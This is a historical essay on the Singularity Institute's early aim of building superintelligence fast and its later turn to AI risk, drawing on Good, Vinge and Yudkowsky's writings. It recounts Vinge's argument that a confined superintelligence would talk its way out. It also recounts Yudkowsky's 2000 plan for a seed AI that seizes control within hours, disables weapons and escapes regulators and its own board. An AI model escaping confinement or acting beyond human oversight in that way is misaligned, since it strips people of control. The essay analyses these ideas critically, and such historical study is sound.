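# How the Singularity Institute Turned from Hastening Superintelligence to Warning of Its Risks

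## The people and ideas behind the Singularity Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its leaders argue that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, and Nate Soares, the president, made that case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the people who started the institute wanted such a machine built soon. Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supplied the first money. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until 2013. They used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's, after which nobody could predict the future.

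The usual account is that Yudkowsky founded the institute to accelerate AI, and that it turned to the risks from 2005. Press accounts are even less precise. In a hostile piece about the book, the New Statesman (2025) wrote that Yudkowsky changed his mind at some point after he "began writing in the early 2000s", but he had written the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, at 17.

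The documents don't fit neatly with the usual account, in which the institute turned to safety in 2005. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed chronology of the organisation, its stated purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are, and stay, beneficial to humans. Some form of safety was therefore part of the mission from 2000, and creating AI was still part of it in 2006. A purpose stated on a tax form is thin evidence of what anyone believed, and "Friendly" could have meant a worked-out plan or little more than a hope. But a later paper from the institute, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has a plainly different aim, to lower the risk of a catastrophe. The institute moved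 from trying to build AI to warning about it sometime between those two statements.

The change is easier to date if three beliefs are considered separately: how powerful a superintelligent machine would be, what goals it would have if nobody took special care over them, and what people ought to do about it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues drew on earlier ideas for all three. Their view of the machine's power, especially, owed a great deal to I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge.

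### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might take over is older than any detailed argument for how they would do it. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from 2011 to 2015, quotes the remark in a chronology of early ideas about AI risk. The statistician Irving John Good explained how machines might take over. He had worked under Turing, among others, at Bletchley Park, the British wartime code-breaking centre, according to *Irving John (Jack) Good*, a short biography from the IEEE Computer Society.

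Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that nearly everyone now quotes. It runs as follows.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
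4. Those machines would be better designers again, and so on through each generation. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good (1962) had already sketched a route to the first ultraintelligent machine in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the hard part was building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce the ancestors of the human baby and only about a million to produce the human form, so he reasoned that most of the difficulty must lie early on. From the lizard, engineers could reach a baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then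 educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that the date would be 1978. By 1965 he would say only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century.

Steps 2 and 3 follow almost from the definition. The argument depends mainly on step 4, which does not. An explosion requires each gain in ability to lead to another quickly enough to keep the process going, but the next improvement might be harder than the last by more than the machine's added skill can make up for. Good raised a similar doubt in a note to the 1962 essay, where he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might run into problems of organisation that it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did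 not. An editorial comment printed after the essay adds that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time to solve. The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University later argued with Yudkowsky at length over how sudden the process would be, and the institute published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Good wrote only briefly about what the machine would want. He thought it needed to be properly "motivated" and saw no great obstacle to this, since a homing missile already behaves as if it had motives. He did notice that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wanted a single machine, eventually, under the control of the United Nations, and he supposed that an American and a Russian machine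 would decide to join up if they met. The essay doesn't explain why they would keep serving anybody after joining.

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, the filmmaker James Barrat points out that people who quote Good usually leave out both this sentence and the proviso about docility. Barrat also describes a biographical note that Good, aged over 80, wrote in the third person for an award ceremony in 1998. Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud, and Barrat believes that perhaps one other person knew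 of it. The note cannot have influenced the young people who were then starting from the 1965 paper, but Good had changed his mind in much the same way that they soon would.

### Vinge's Singularity

Good did not use the word "Singularity", which Vernor Vinge popularized in this sense. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented a paper on the subject at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent; a large network might "wake up" together with its users; the interface between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists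 might improve the human brain.

Vinge explained why progress would then speed up by comparing people with animals. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tests each variation in the world. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from humans roughly as much as humans differ from the lower animals. Vinge chose the word "singularity" because the old models of how the world works would fail past that point. He said science-fiction writers had already felt it as an opaque wall across the future.

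Vinge thought Good had the runaway right and had stopped short of its most disturbing consequence. A machine of that sort would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He took the obvious remedies in turn and rejected each of them:

- **Bans.** Every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first.
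- **Confinement.** Eric Drexler, the engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed keeping superhuman machines shut in and examining their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door.
- **Built-in rules**, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Rules strict enough to work would leave the machine less able than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous model.

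Vinge argues both points briefly. The argument about competition is stronger because it relies only on assumptions about the people building the machine. The argument about the prisoner assumes that a machine would want to get out of the house, as a human would, but Vinge gives no reason why it would. The institute later devoted a good part of its work to this question of what an AI wants by default.

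Vinge thought that if nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity, the result could be "pretty bad". The human race might physically die out, and that was perhaps not the most frightening possibility, since the new minds might keep human-level ones as components, some of which would only process signals. He had hoped that what he called intelligence amplification, meaning better tools and interfaces for human minds, would be a safer road, and he also thought it much easier than pure AI. By the end of the paper he was no longer sure it was safer, because humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and a creature built from scratch might turn out more benign than one with a kernel "based on fang and talon". He still thought people had some freedom over how the Singularity started, since they would be the ones to start it.

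Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. In that case, nobody would be able to automate hardware design, so progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever "wake up."

The word soon acquired a second sense. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) did most to popularise it, used it for the point at which steadily accelerating technology transforms human life, which he expected around 2045. *The Singularity Wars*, an account by a sympathetic observer of the institute, contrasts this "Accelerating Change" with the intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky favoured. One could happen without the other, since Kurzweil's version depends on trends across many technologies, while Good's needs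 only one machine that is good enough at designing machines.

### Seed AI, superintelligence and nanotechnology

The institute's writers added some terms of their own. A *superintelligence* is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Speed alone would not make a mind superintelligent. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run fast for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

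A *seed AI* starts below the human level and is built to improve its own design repeatedly. In Good's argument, the explosion begins only once somebody has built a machine better than the best human designers, which is a very large first step. A seed AI only has to program well enough to make a somewhat better version of itself, so a small team could hope to write one. The doubt about step 4 applies more strongly here, because a weak programmer may run out of improvements it can find long before it becomes a strong one.

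*Molecular nanotechnology*, which Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986), is the proposal to build things molecule by molecule, using machines that are themselves of molecular size. If such machines could copy themselves, a few would soon become very many. Enthusiasts looked forward to cheap manufacture of almost anything and to the repair of bodies cell by cell. Drexler himself coined the name "gray goo" for a disaster in which the copying gets out of control and the machines consume all living matter. Nanotechnology mattered to the argument about AI because an AI that could design such machines would soon be able to act on the physical world.

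### Extropians and Singularitarians

The people who took these ideas seriously in the 1990s were mostly transhumanists, who believe that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. Many of them met on an email list run by the Extropy Institute in California. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, describes the Extropians as a libertarian branch of the movement that discussed genetic modification, nanotechnology and moving minds into computers, and advocated artificial superintelligence as a means to these ends.

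Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then studying in London, joined the discussions in 1996 and soon afterwards co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic and less libertarian. He later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the danger. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that one of his early recruits at Oxford was Anders Sandberg, another Extropian. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that he had taken little interest in conventional philosophy because there is not much sense in spending today digging with a small shovel if a giant bulldozer is due tomorrow. He thought it might still be worth putting up a signpost so that the bulldozer digs in the right place. Someone who expects superintelligence can conclude that all effort should go into making it arrive sooner,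 or into steering it. The institute's founders began much nearer to the first conclusion.

Hanson was also an Extropian, as was Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build his own general, human-like intelligence and never became as alarmed as Yudkowsky. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, became involved later, as a donor. His first large contribution matched other people's gifts up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06.

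Yudkowsky was a regular on the Extropians list, where he signed his messages "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity", but he wanted a narrower and more practical group. In March 1999 he started a list for Singularitarians. SL4 followed in February 2000. Its name was short for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. Before the institute existed, SL4's members were already discussing both superintelligent AI and existential risks, meaning risks that would end humanity or permanently destroy its potential.

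As used in 1991, "Singularitarian" covered anyone who believed in the concept of the Singularity. Yudkowsky narrowed the meaning in June 1999, in a reply to Extropians who were drawing up a timeline of the years to 2020. Yudkowsky's *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project* (1999) suggests the whole difference is that a futurist sees possibilities and "a Singularitarian sees goals". Good and Vinge had both offered dated forecasts. Yudkowsky mentioned in the same message that he had just begun to map the steps from the existing software industry to coding a transhuman AI, and within six months he had published a plan for doing so.

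## 1996–2000: the case for building superintelligence as fast as possible

The plan Yudkowsky published in January 2000 was the longest statement of a case he had been making since he was 17. In *Sites*, a message announcing "Staring into the Singularity" to his fellow Extropians, Yudkowsky (1996) promised readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He called it interim because he did not claim to know what life was for. He thought a mind much smarter than a human's could find out, and that until one existed, the best thing anyone could do was help create it.

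Yudkowsky also argued in the essay that the Singularity was near. A blogger copied one version of the essay's opening into the post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AIs as able as people take over the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). Using estimates for the brain and for the hardware of the day, Yudkowsky calculated a date of 2021 and added that he would like to do it sooner. The calculation assumes that thinking is the only slow part of making a faster computer, but a chip factory takes time to build however fast its designers think. In his later documents, the AI improves mainly by rewriting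 its own software, which doesn't require a factory.

Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to be far beyond human understanding. In a December 1996 message, he described a single step up in intelligence as a change that makes obvious everything a mind could once grasp only with effort. A mind one step above humans would take in all of human knowledge instantly, as people take in a picture. He thought anyone with enough computing power could engineer such a step fairly easily.

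Yudkowsky based his case for building a superintelligence soon on three premises: it would be moral, it would prevent about 150,000 deaths a day, and a war fought with nanotechnology might kill everyone before anyone built one.

### Why a superintelligence would be moral

Yudkowsky's trust in superintelligence began with his respect for intelligence. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, a memoir he wrote years later, he recalled being told that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, and dismissing this as denial. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his own code of ethics, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation between selfish people, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality" with it. The chimpanzee example is a good reason to think that moral reasoning requires some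 intelligence, but not that a more intelligent mind will care more about morality.

Yudkowsky also had a more careful argument, which he gave when a list member called Twirlip asked how he could be so sure of himself. He said that people hold most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone might cross the room to get a tissue, and want the tissue to stop an itch. A mind that can question its goals will drop the goal of crossing the room if there is a tissue within reach. A mind that questions all its goals will follow each chain of reasons back, looking for a goal that justifies itself. Yudkowsky called that goal the Meaning of Life. The desires that evolution gave people do not qualify, because evolution installed them without any justification. He reasoned that a goal that justified itself would hold for every mind, just as a correct explanation of consciousness would apply to every mind.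 He concluded that superintelligences, which he called "Powers", would find this goal and act on it, so they would be ethical and would not kill anyone off.

Yudkowsky wrote that if human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know it, and that if they have none, then "ethically speaking" he did not care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. At the end of the same month, he advised AI designers to program the machines right, give them "ethics instead of emotion", and let them loose.

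Within two years, Yudkowsky had stopped thinking that a moral superintelligence would necessarily be good for people. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he admitted that he had got large parts of "Staring into the Singularity" wrong. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but he now thought they might take humans apart anyway, because simple efficiency might require it. He was willing to accept that his only reward might be a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the whole human race. He asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die while giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his commitment to the Singularity stayed much the same whether he put the chances of the darker possibilities at 0% or at 90%.

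In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) reduced the fate of humanity to three questions. He asked whether superintelligences need atoms or anything else in limited supply, whether they consider humans valuable, and, if they do, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they do not value humans and need atoms, "we're dead". If they do not value humans but need nothing, they probably leave people alone or give them all the computing capacity they want. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question, and the arguments changed from month to month. He concluded that he had no idea what the answers were and did not need to know.

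By 1998 he had already described the outcome his institute would later warn about. He did not weigh it in deciding what to do, because he believed that an AI that killed everyone for their atoms would be acting on a correct goal. In the same document he argued that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that true beliefs survive an increase in intelligence better than false ones. He reasoned that an AI would rewrite itself many times on its way to superintelligence. An arbitrary goal that lapsed at any stage would not return, while a goal with good reasons behind it would gain support as the AI learned more. He gave an 85% chance that there was a level of intelligence beyond which rational goals were certain to win. He called a superintelligence with essentially arbitrary goals, perhaps ones programmed by humans, "very slightly plausible". Philosophers now use the term orthogonality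 for the contrary view, that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

The weak point is the idea that an AI would discard a goal for lacking a justification. It would do so only if it already wanted its goals to be justified. Yudkowsky mostly treated this desire as part of being intelligent, but in his own design the programmer had to supply it. In *Comparative AI disasters*, he imagined that he and Nick Bostrom had each built an AI to Yudkowsky's architecture. Bostrom's version starts with the fixed goal of maximising joy, and Bostrom has either deleted the part that checks whether goals are justified or exempted the initial goal from it. A programmer could evidently leave out this check, and then nothing would push the AI's goals towards the truth.

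In February 1999 Yudkowsky told Bostrom that posthumans would find their own goals, because any goal system using a certain kind of probabilistic logic would generate goals whatever it started with. He called this a specific formal result. Bostrom replied "What?!?", and Yudkowsky referred him to "Coding a Transhuman AI", his long technical description of a seed AI.

Yudkowsky also believed that mistakes would be harmless. In December 1998, another list member asked what would stop an AI from deciding that life was pointless and turning itself off. Yudkowsky answered that nothing would. He said that an error by a programmer in the AI's reasoning about goals would most likely make the reasoning collapse and the machine shut down, which he compared to a fail-safe in engineering. On this view, an AI left to itself would end up with either the right goal or no goal, and the main danger would come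 from people who insisted on giving it a goal.

### The argument from the meaning of life

By 1997 Yudkowsky wanted an argument for building superintelligence that nobody could escape, whatever their moral views. He reconstructed it years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He was writing from memory, did not trust his own reassembly of the pieces, and found his old work too painful to reread. But the central step does appear in documents from the time, including *Singularity Analysis*, so the reconstruction is probably fair. It goes like this:

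1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome has a utility (a numerical value) of zero, and it makes no difference what anyone does.
3. A person deciding what to do can therefore ignore that case, and act as if life has a meaning without knowing what the meaning is.
4. Humans are still arguing about what it is, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
5. A superintelligence could solve it. Building one is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is.

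The third step relies on expected utility, the standard way of ranking actions under uncertainty. For each action, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If p is the probability that life has a meaning, and U(A) is how well action A serves that meaning, then

expected utility of A = p × U(A) + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term is zero for every action, so it cannot affect which action ranks highest. Even someone who thinks life is 99% likely to be meaningless should choose the action with the highest U(A).

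The argument included a reply to anyone who feared that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. The reply was that such a person must be claiming either that wiping out humanity is right, in which case there is no objection to it, or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine is no worse than not building it.

Yudkowsky intended to build the same reasoning into an AI that would begin with no goals. It would consider two possibilities, that some goals have value and that none do. Because the second would give it no reason to do anything, it would act on the first by trying to discover which goals were valuable. He called this an Interim Goal System and the human equivalent the Interim Meaning of Life.

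The arithmetic in step 3 is sound. As Yudkowsky later noticed, it would work equally well if every outcome had a utility of 100, since all that matters is that the outcomes score the same. The first step is the one that fails, and a reader on the list spotted the problem at the time. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" are not the only possibilities. Dan Fabulich had goals that were perfectly real and that had value to him and to nobody else. Allowing for this adds a term to the sum. Let s be the probability that value depends on what people care about, and V(A) how well action A serves that. Then

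expected utility of A = p × U(A) + s × V(A) + (1 − p − s) × 0.

The new term does not cancel, because some actions serve what people care about better than others. Nearly everyone cares a great deal about staying alive, so an action that might kill everyone scores very badly on this term. This gives a person who fears extinction a third reply, that killing everyone would be terrible by human standards, whether or not any other standards exist.

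Yudkowsky answered Fabulich the same day. He said that his old account of the Interim Goal System was out of date and that he had separated the system from the idea of objective morality. The AI, he said, needed only to assume that one of its options was the "most correct", and readers could add "to the AI" if they wished. This change repairs the AI's reasoning, but if the AI does whatever is most correct to the AI, people can no longer infer that it will do what is right.

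In the later essay Yudkowsky traced the error to what he had meant by "should". He had pictured it as a pure force of argument that would bind any mind able to follow it. Without noticing, he had assumed that whatever logic compels an arbitrary mind is also what humans mean by "right". But a proof that would move every sufficiently intelligent machine to turn the Earth into heat would not make that result good in the ordinary sense of the word, and killing six billion people would still be wrong in that sense if no such proof existed.

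Step 5 also has a gap, because someone who does not know the meaning of life does not know that building a superintelligence serves it. The machine might discover what was valuable only after destroying it. Gathering information before acting is usually sensible, but here gathering it meant taking the most irreversible action available.

### Deaths, and the race with nanotechnology

The other two premises were about the harm of waiting. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to end ageing, disease and violent death almost at once. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he imagined the planetary death rate of 150,000 a day coming "to a screeching halt". About 55 million people die each year at that rate, so reaching the Singularity in 2005 instead of 2010 would save some 270 million.

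Attributing 270 million deaths to a five-year delay assumes that the machine would save people. Those deaths would have been between 4% and 5% of the world's population of about six billion. Counting only people then alive, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of the AI killing everyone by more than about five percentage points. Yudkowsky did not make this comparison, and he had no reason to if the AI was bound to be moral.

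The nanotechnology premise does not depend on the death rate, and it set his deadline. To work it out, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's date at the current rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | even odds by 2010, or earlier |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices joining minds to computers | 2020 |
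| People with brains modified in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading (moving a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |

Yudkowsky thought that without extra effort, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology, but that money and programmers could speed it up fairly easily. Some people hoped for a superintelligence that had once been human, but he thought uploading was further off than AI and harder to speed up, so it could not arrive in time.

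Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology would quickly lead to nuclear war, nanotechnological war or something worse. He expected powerful organisations to develop its military uses at full speed, shut everyone else out, and immediately use their lead for blackmail or attack. He also expected individuals to try to hack into the systems or seize control of them. He thought that nanotechnological weapons lacked the limitations that made nuclear war unlikely. Most of the Earth's population would probably be casualties, he believed, and there was a significant chance that nobody would survive. He considered war far more likely, and far more deadly, than an accidental outbreak of grey goo.

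The forecast had little detail behind it. Yudkowsky admitted that he struggled to visualise the descent into chaos and had found no account of what nanotechnology could do at each stage. He relied on a few essays and a discussion on the Extropians' list. The plan depended on a 2010 deadline, which passed without anyone having built self-copying molecular machines. But he took the danger seriously at the time. He proposed designing survival stations in space in advance, and storing knowledge of AI where it might outlast a nuclear war, perhaps in Australia, so that the survivors would have a better chance in the next race.

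He projected that if nobody intervened, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world. He wrote that people therefore could not risk being "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced the finished plan to the list on January 1, as a document of about 400 kilobytes. The target was 2010 if work began soon, but he wrote in the plan that 2005 would be better.

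He did not believe that any single team could write a mind from scratch in that time, so he proposed to get an industry to do most of the work. The main stages were these:

1. **A programming language**, called Flare, whose programs other programs could easily read, annotate and rewrite.
2. **An open-source AI framework**, called Aicore. Volunteers would improve the core, as they did with the Linux operating system, and anyone could add modules that let it reason about a particular subject, such as cash flow.
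3. **An AI industry.** The first product would be help for programmers. By Yudkowsky's figures, information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies would pay well for anything that made software cheaper to write and debug.
4. **A self-optimising compiler**, meaning an AI that understood programs well enough to translate and speed up any of them, including itself.
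5. **A seed AI**, called Elisson, which would assemble everything the industry had learned and go on to redesign itself.

Yudkowsky's evidence that this could work was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had come up with useful new ideas in areas from game-playing to chip design. He considered it the only real attempt to design an artificial mind. He found this "oddly comforting" because it meant there was no long history of failure to explain, though most people would consider one promising program a weak basis for a ten-year schedule.

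Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would get the project started and that $300,000 in all would ensure it lasted three years. The money would support one programmer working on Flare and Yudkowsky working on Aicore. He thought that with around $10 million the institute could employ full teams and professional writers, and that with $100 million to $1 billion it "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". He expected most of the money to come from Silicon Valley millionaires. He also expected to need about four years to attract a substantial number of users, and admitted that this made the date on his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt a little unrealistic.

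The final stage depended on a fast jump from below human intelligence to far above it. Max More, a leading Extropian, was sure that somebody would build human-level AI but doubted that it would immediately become drastically superhuman. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised and gave it his longest answer. An AI's intelligence depends on its computing power and on how efficiently it uses that power. A gain in intelligence lets it rewrite its code to be more efficient, which produces a further gain. The outcome depends on the size of each gain compared with the one before. If each gain is half as large as the last, the total approaches twice the first gain and the AI stops improving, but if each is at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit. This comparison makes the doubt about Good's intelligence explosion more precise.

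Yudkowsky conceded that More had a point, since all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence and a universal bottleneck at that level might be the reason. But he replied that humans do not design their own brains, so the point where evolution stopped is little evidence of where a self-designing machine would stop. He added that a human-level AI could do things no human programmer can, such as examine a million possibilities in a fraction of a second and perceive computer code as directly as people perceive shapes. He guessed that the AI would get stuck below the human level, while it still could not understand its own architecture, and then quickly surpass humans once it broke through. If it did stall at the human level, he thought growing computing power would free it within ten years. He presented all this as educated guesswork and repeated several times that More could be right.

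Yudkowsky wrote more confidently in the plan. He argued that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, so programming ability must rise steeply around the human level. Once Elisson seemed ready, the institute would run it on its own machines if they were good enough, or else quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days for a couple of million dollars. The institute would also have a small nanotechnology laboratory ready in its basement, with a microscope able to manipulate single atoms, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He expected Elisson to develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. Tiny machines would then spread across the world unnoticed until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

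*The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had already given an hour-by-hour version of the list. In it, the AI begins to rewrite itself at nine in the morning, Eastern time, on 8 January 2008, and only the people in one room at the institute can see it happening. By ten it has taken over the laboratory, and by eleven its machines are multiplying in the atmosphere. The Singularity arrives everywhere at two in the afternoon, with "No time to panic." Nobody outside the institute has any say in what happens, and the staff have about five hours to notice a mistake.

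### Regulation, secrecy and control

Yudkowsky expected many people to object if they understood the plan. He wanted supporters to be ready to fight any attempt to regulate AI, and to evade any rules that passed. He thought a complete ban on AI research unlikely in the United States, but expected hostile politicians to cut off government funding or require public disclosure. If new laws became too much of a nuisance, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, to China. In the meantime, he wanted it to keep copies of its materials in several offshore locations and be prepared to go underground, with anonymous contributors submitting encrypted code. He had dropped an earlier idea of running the final program across the internet, largely because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

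Yudkowsky held as a principle that trying to suppress a technology only does more damage. Vinge had argued that a ban merely lets somebody else develop the technology first. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that there was a slight chance legislators would leave the project alone if they could see that it would move abroad.

Yudkowsky was less consistent about secrecy. In the plan he hoped to reach the Singularity without it ever becoming a public issue, yet he published that hope on the open web and thought it was wrong to lie to readers. When a list member pointed out that the Singularity Institute could hardly put out a press release without using the word "Singularity", he called it a good point. He said that a project that was too quiet would not attract resources, and that opponents would accuse it of trying to end life as people knew it whether or not it admitted this. He still thought honesty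 was the best policy when in doubt.

He was as wary of the institute's own board as he was of governments. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is ready to run and the directors lose their nerve or, worse, meddle with its design and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws". He wanted engineers to decide the AI's goals as they would any other technical question, and he opposed leaving the decision to a board or to a vote, whether of Singularitarians or of the whole planet. The staff would have the right to leave with the code if the directors interfered. He reasoned that someone who understood the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal" on purpose.

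With that remark, Yudkowsky concedes that some ways of programming the AI would be suicidal. He also wanted the later versions of Aicore to have a safe goal system, with almost all the precautions suitable for a real AI, in case one of them took off unexpectedly. So the plan already contained a little of what the institute would soon call Friendly AI. But these precautions take up very little of a long document, and Yudkowsky worried much more about what frightened people might do to the AI's goals than about what those goals would be without interference.

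### The two actions

In an appendix to the plan, Yudkowsky explained that he again used expected utility to choose between possible futures. He illustrated the method with two actions but did not work out which had the higher expected utility. The last row of this table is not in his example and is calculated by subtraction.

| Future | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanowar | 30% | 20% |
| Singularity | 50% | 45% |
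| Anything else | 20% | 35% |

Action 1 makes both the Singularity and the war more likely. To compare the two actions, give nanowar a value of 0, the Singularity a value of 1, and everything else a value of v, somewhere in between. Then

Action 1 = 0.50 + 0.20v

Action 2 = 0.45 + 0.35v.

Action 1 is better if v is less than one third, and Action 2 is better if it is more. If "anything else" means ordinary life carrying on tolerably well, and this is worth half as much as a Singularity, Action 2 scores 0.625 and Action 1 scores 0.60. If ordinary life is worth only a tenth as much, Action 1 scores 0.52 and Action 2 scores 0.485.

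Yudkowsky held that life as people knew it was unstable and would end either when humans blew themselves up or when they invented better minds. On this view, a world that had so far avoided both outcomes would still reach one of them eventually, so its value, v, could be no more than its chance of reaching a Singularity. Since he expected an unaltered future to end in destruction, he had to put that chance low, probably below a third. By his own reasoning, then, he should choose Action 1 and accept a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of nanowar in return for a five-point increase in the chance of a Singularity. In practice he never did such sums. He thought it enough to get the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten, and to distrust the method whenever a small change in the assumptions would change the answer.

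The example has no row for a superintelligence that kills everyone. Adding one can reverse the result even for someone who gives ordinary life no value. Suppose Action 1 is the hurried course, and a hurried Singularity has a 20% chance of killing everyone, while the slower one under Action 2 has a 10% chance. The chance of a good Singularity is then 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% with Action 1 and 0.45 × 0.90 = 40.5% with Action 2, so the 10-point reduction in risk is enough to outweigh the whole advantage of speed.

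Yudkowsky left the row out because of how he defined success. For a Singularitarian, he wrote, the Singularity meant that at least one mind beyond the human level existed and had enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. Failure meant an event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. He thought most of his readers would want to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, and would count billions of deaths in a war as at least a partial failure. But if a superintelligence took humanity apart for its atoms, intelligent life would still exist, so the plan would have succeeded by these definitions.

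The first of Yudkowsky's rules for choosing among futures was "Don't toast the planet; don't lose permanently." He wanted to build superintelligence quickly because he thought the human race would probably destroy itself otherwise. He stopped favoring speed only when he came to believe that the AI itself could cause a permanent loss.

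## 2000–2002: the institute is founded and safety is added to the plan

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, almost seven months after Yudkowsky published his plan. By then he had a new version of his seed AI design, "Coding a Transhuman AI". He had told the Extropians in May that with this version, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The new design changed his strategy. He now wanted a private team to write the seed AI in three stages, without the open-source industry he had hoped to start. Large parts of the plan were marked obsolete on 1 September, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

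Yudkowsky's aim stayed the same. In early September Natasha Vita-More, a fellow transhumanist, asked whether the institute meant to do research on the coming Singularity or to exercise a belief system. "Neither," he replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He said he and his colleagues knew this was far more promising than any other course of action, and that time was valuable. Brian Atkins, who signed his message as the institute's director, added that somebody else was already handling conferences and publicity.

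The institute meant to speed up the arrival of advanced AI by building it itself. The usual account, given in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, is that it was founded "to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence", which is accurate about speed but suggests helping a field along. When the institute received tax-exempt status in April 2001, it sent an announcement to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler chaired. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* says the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond the human level. The institute was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects.

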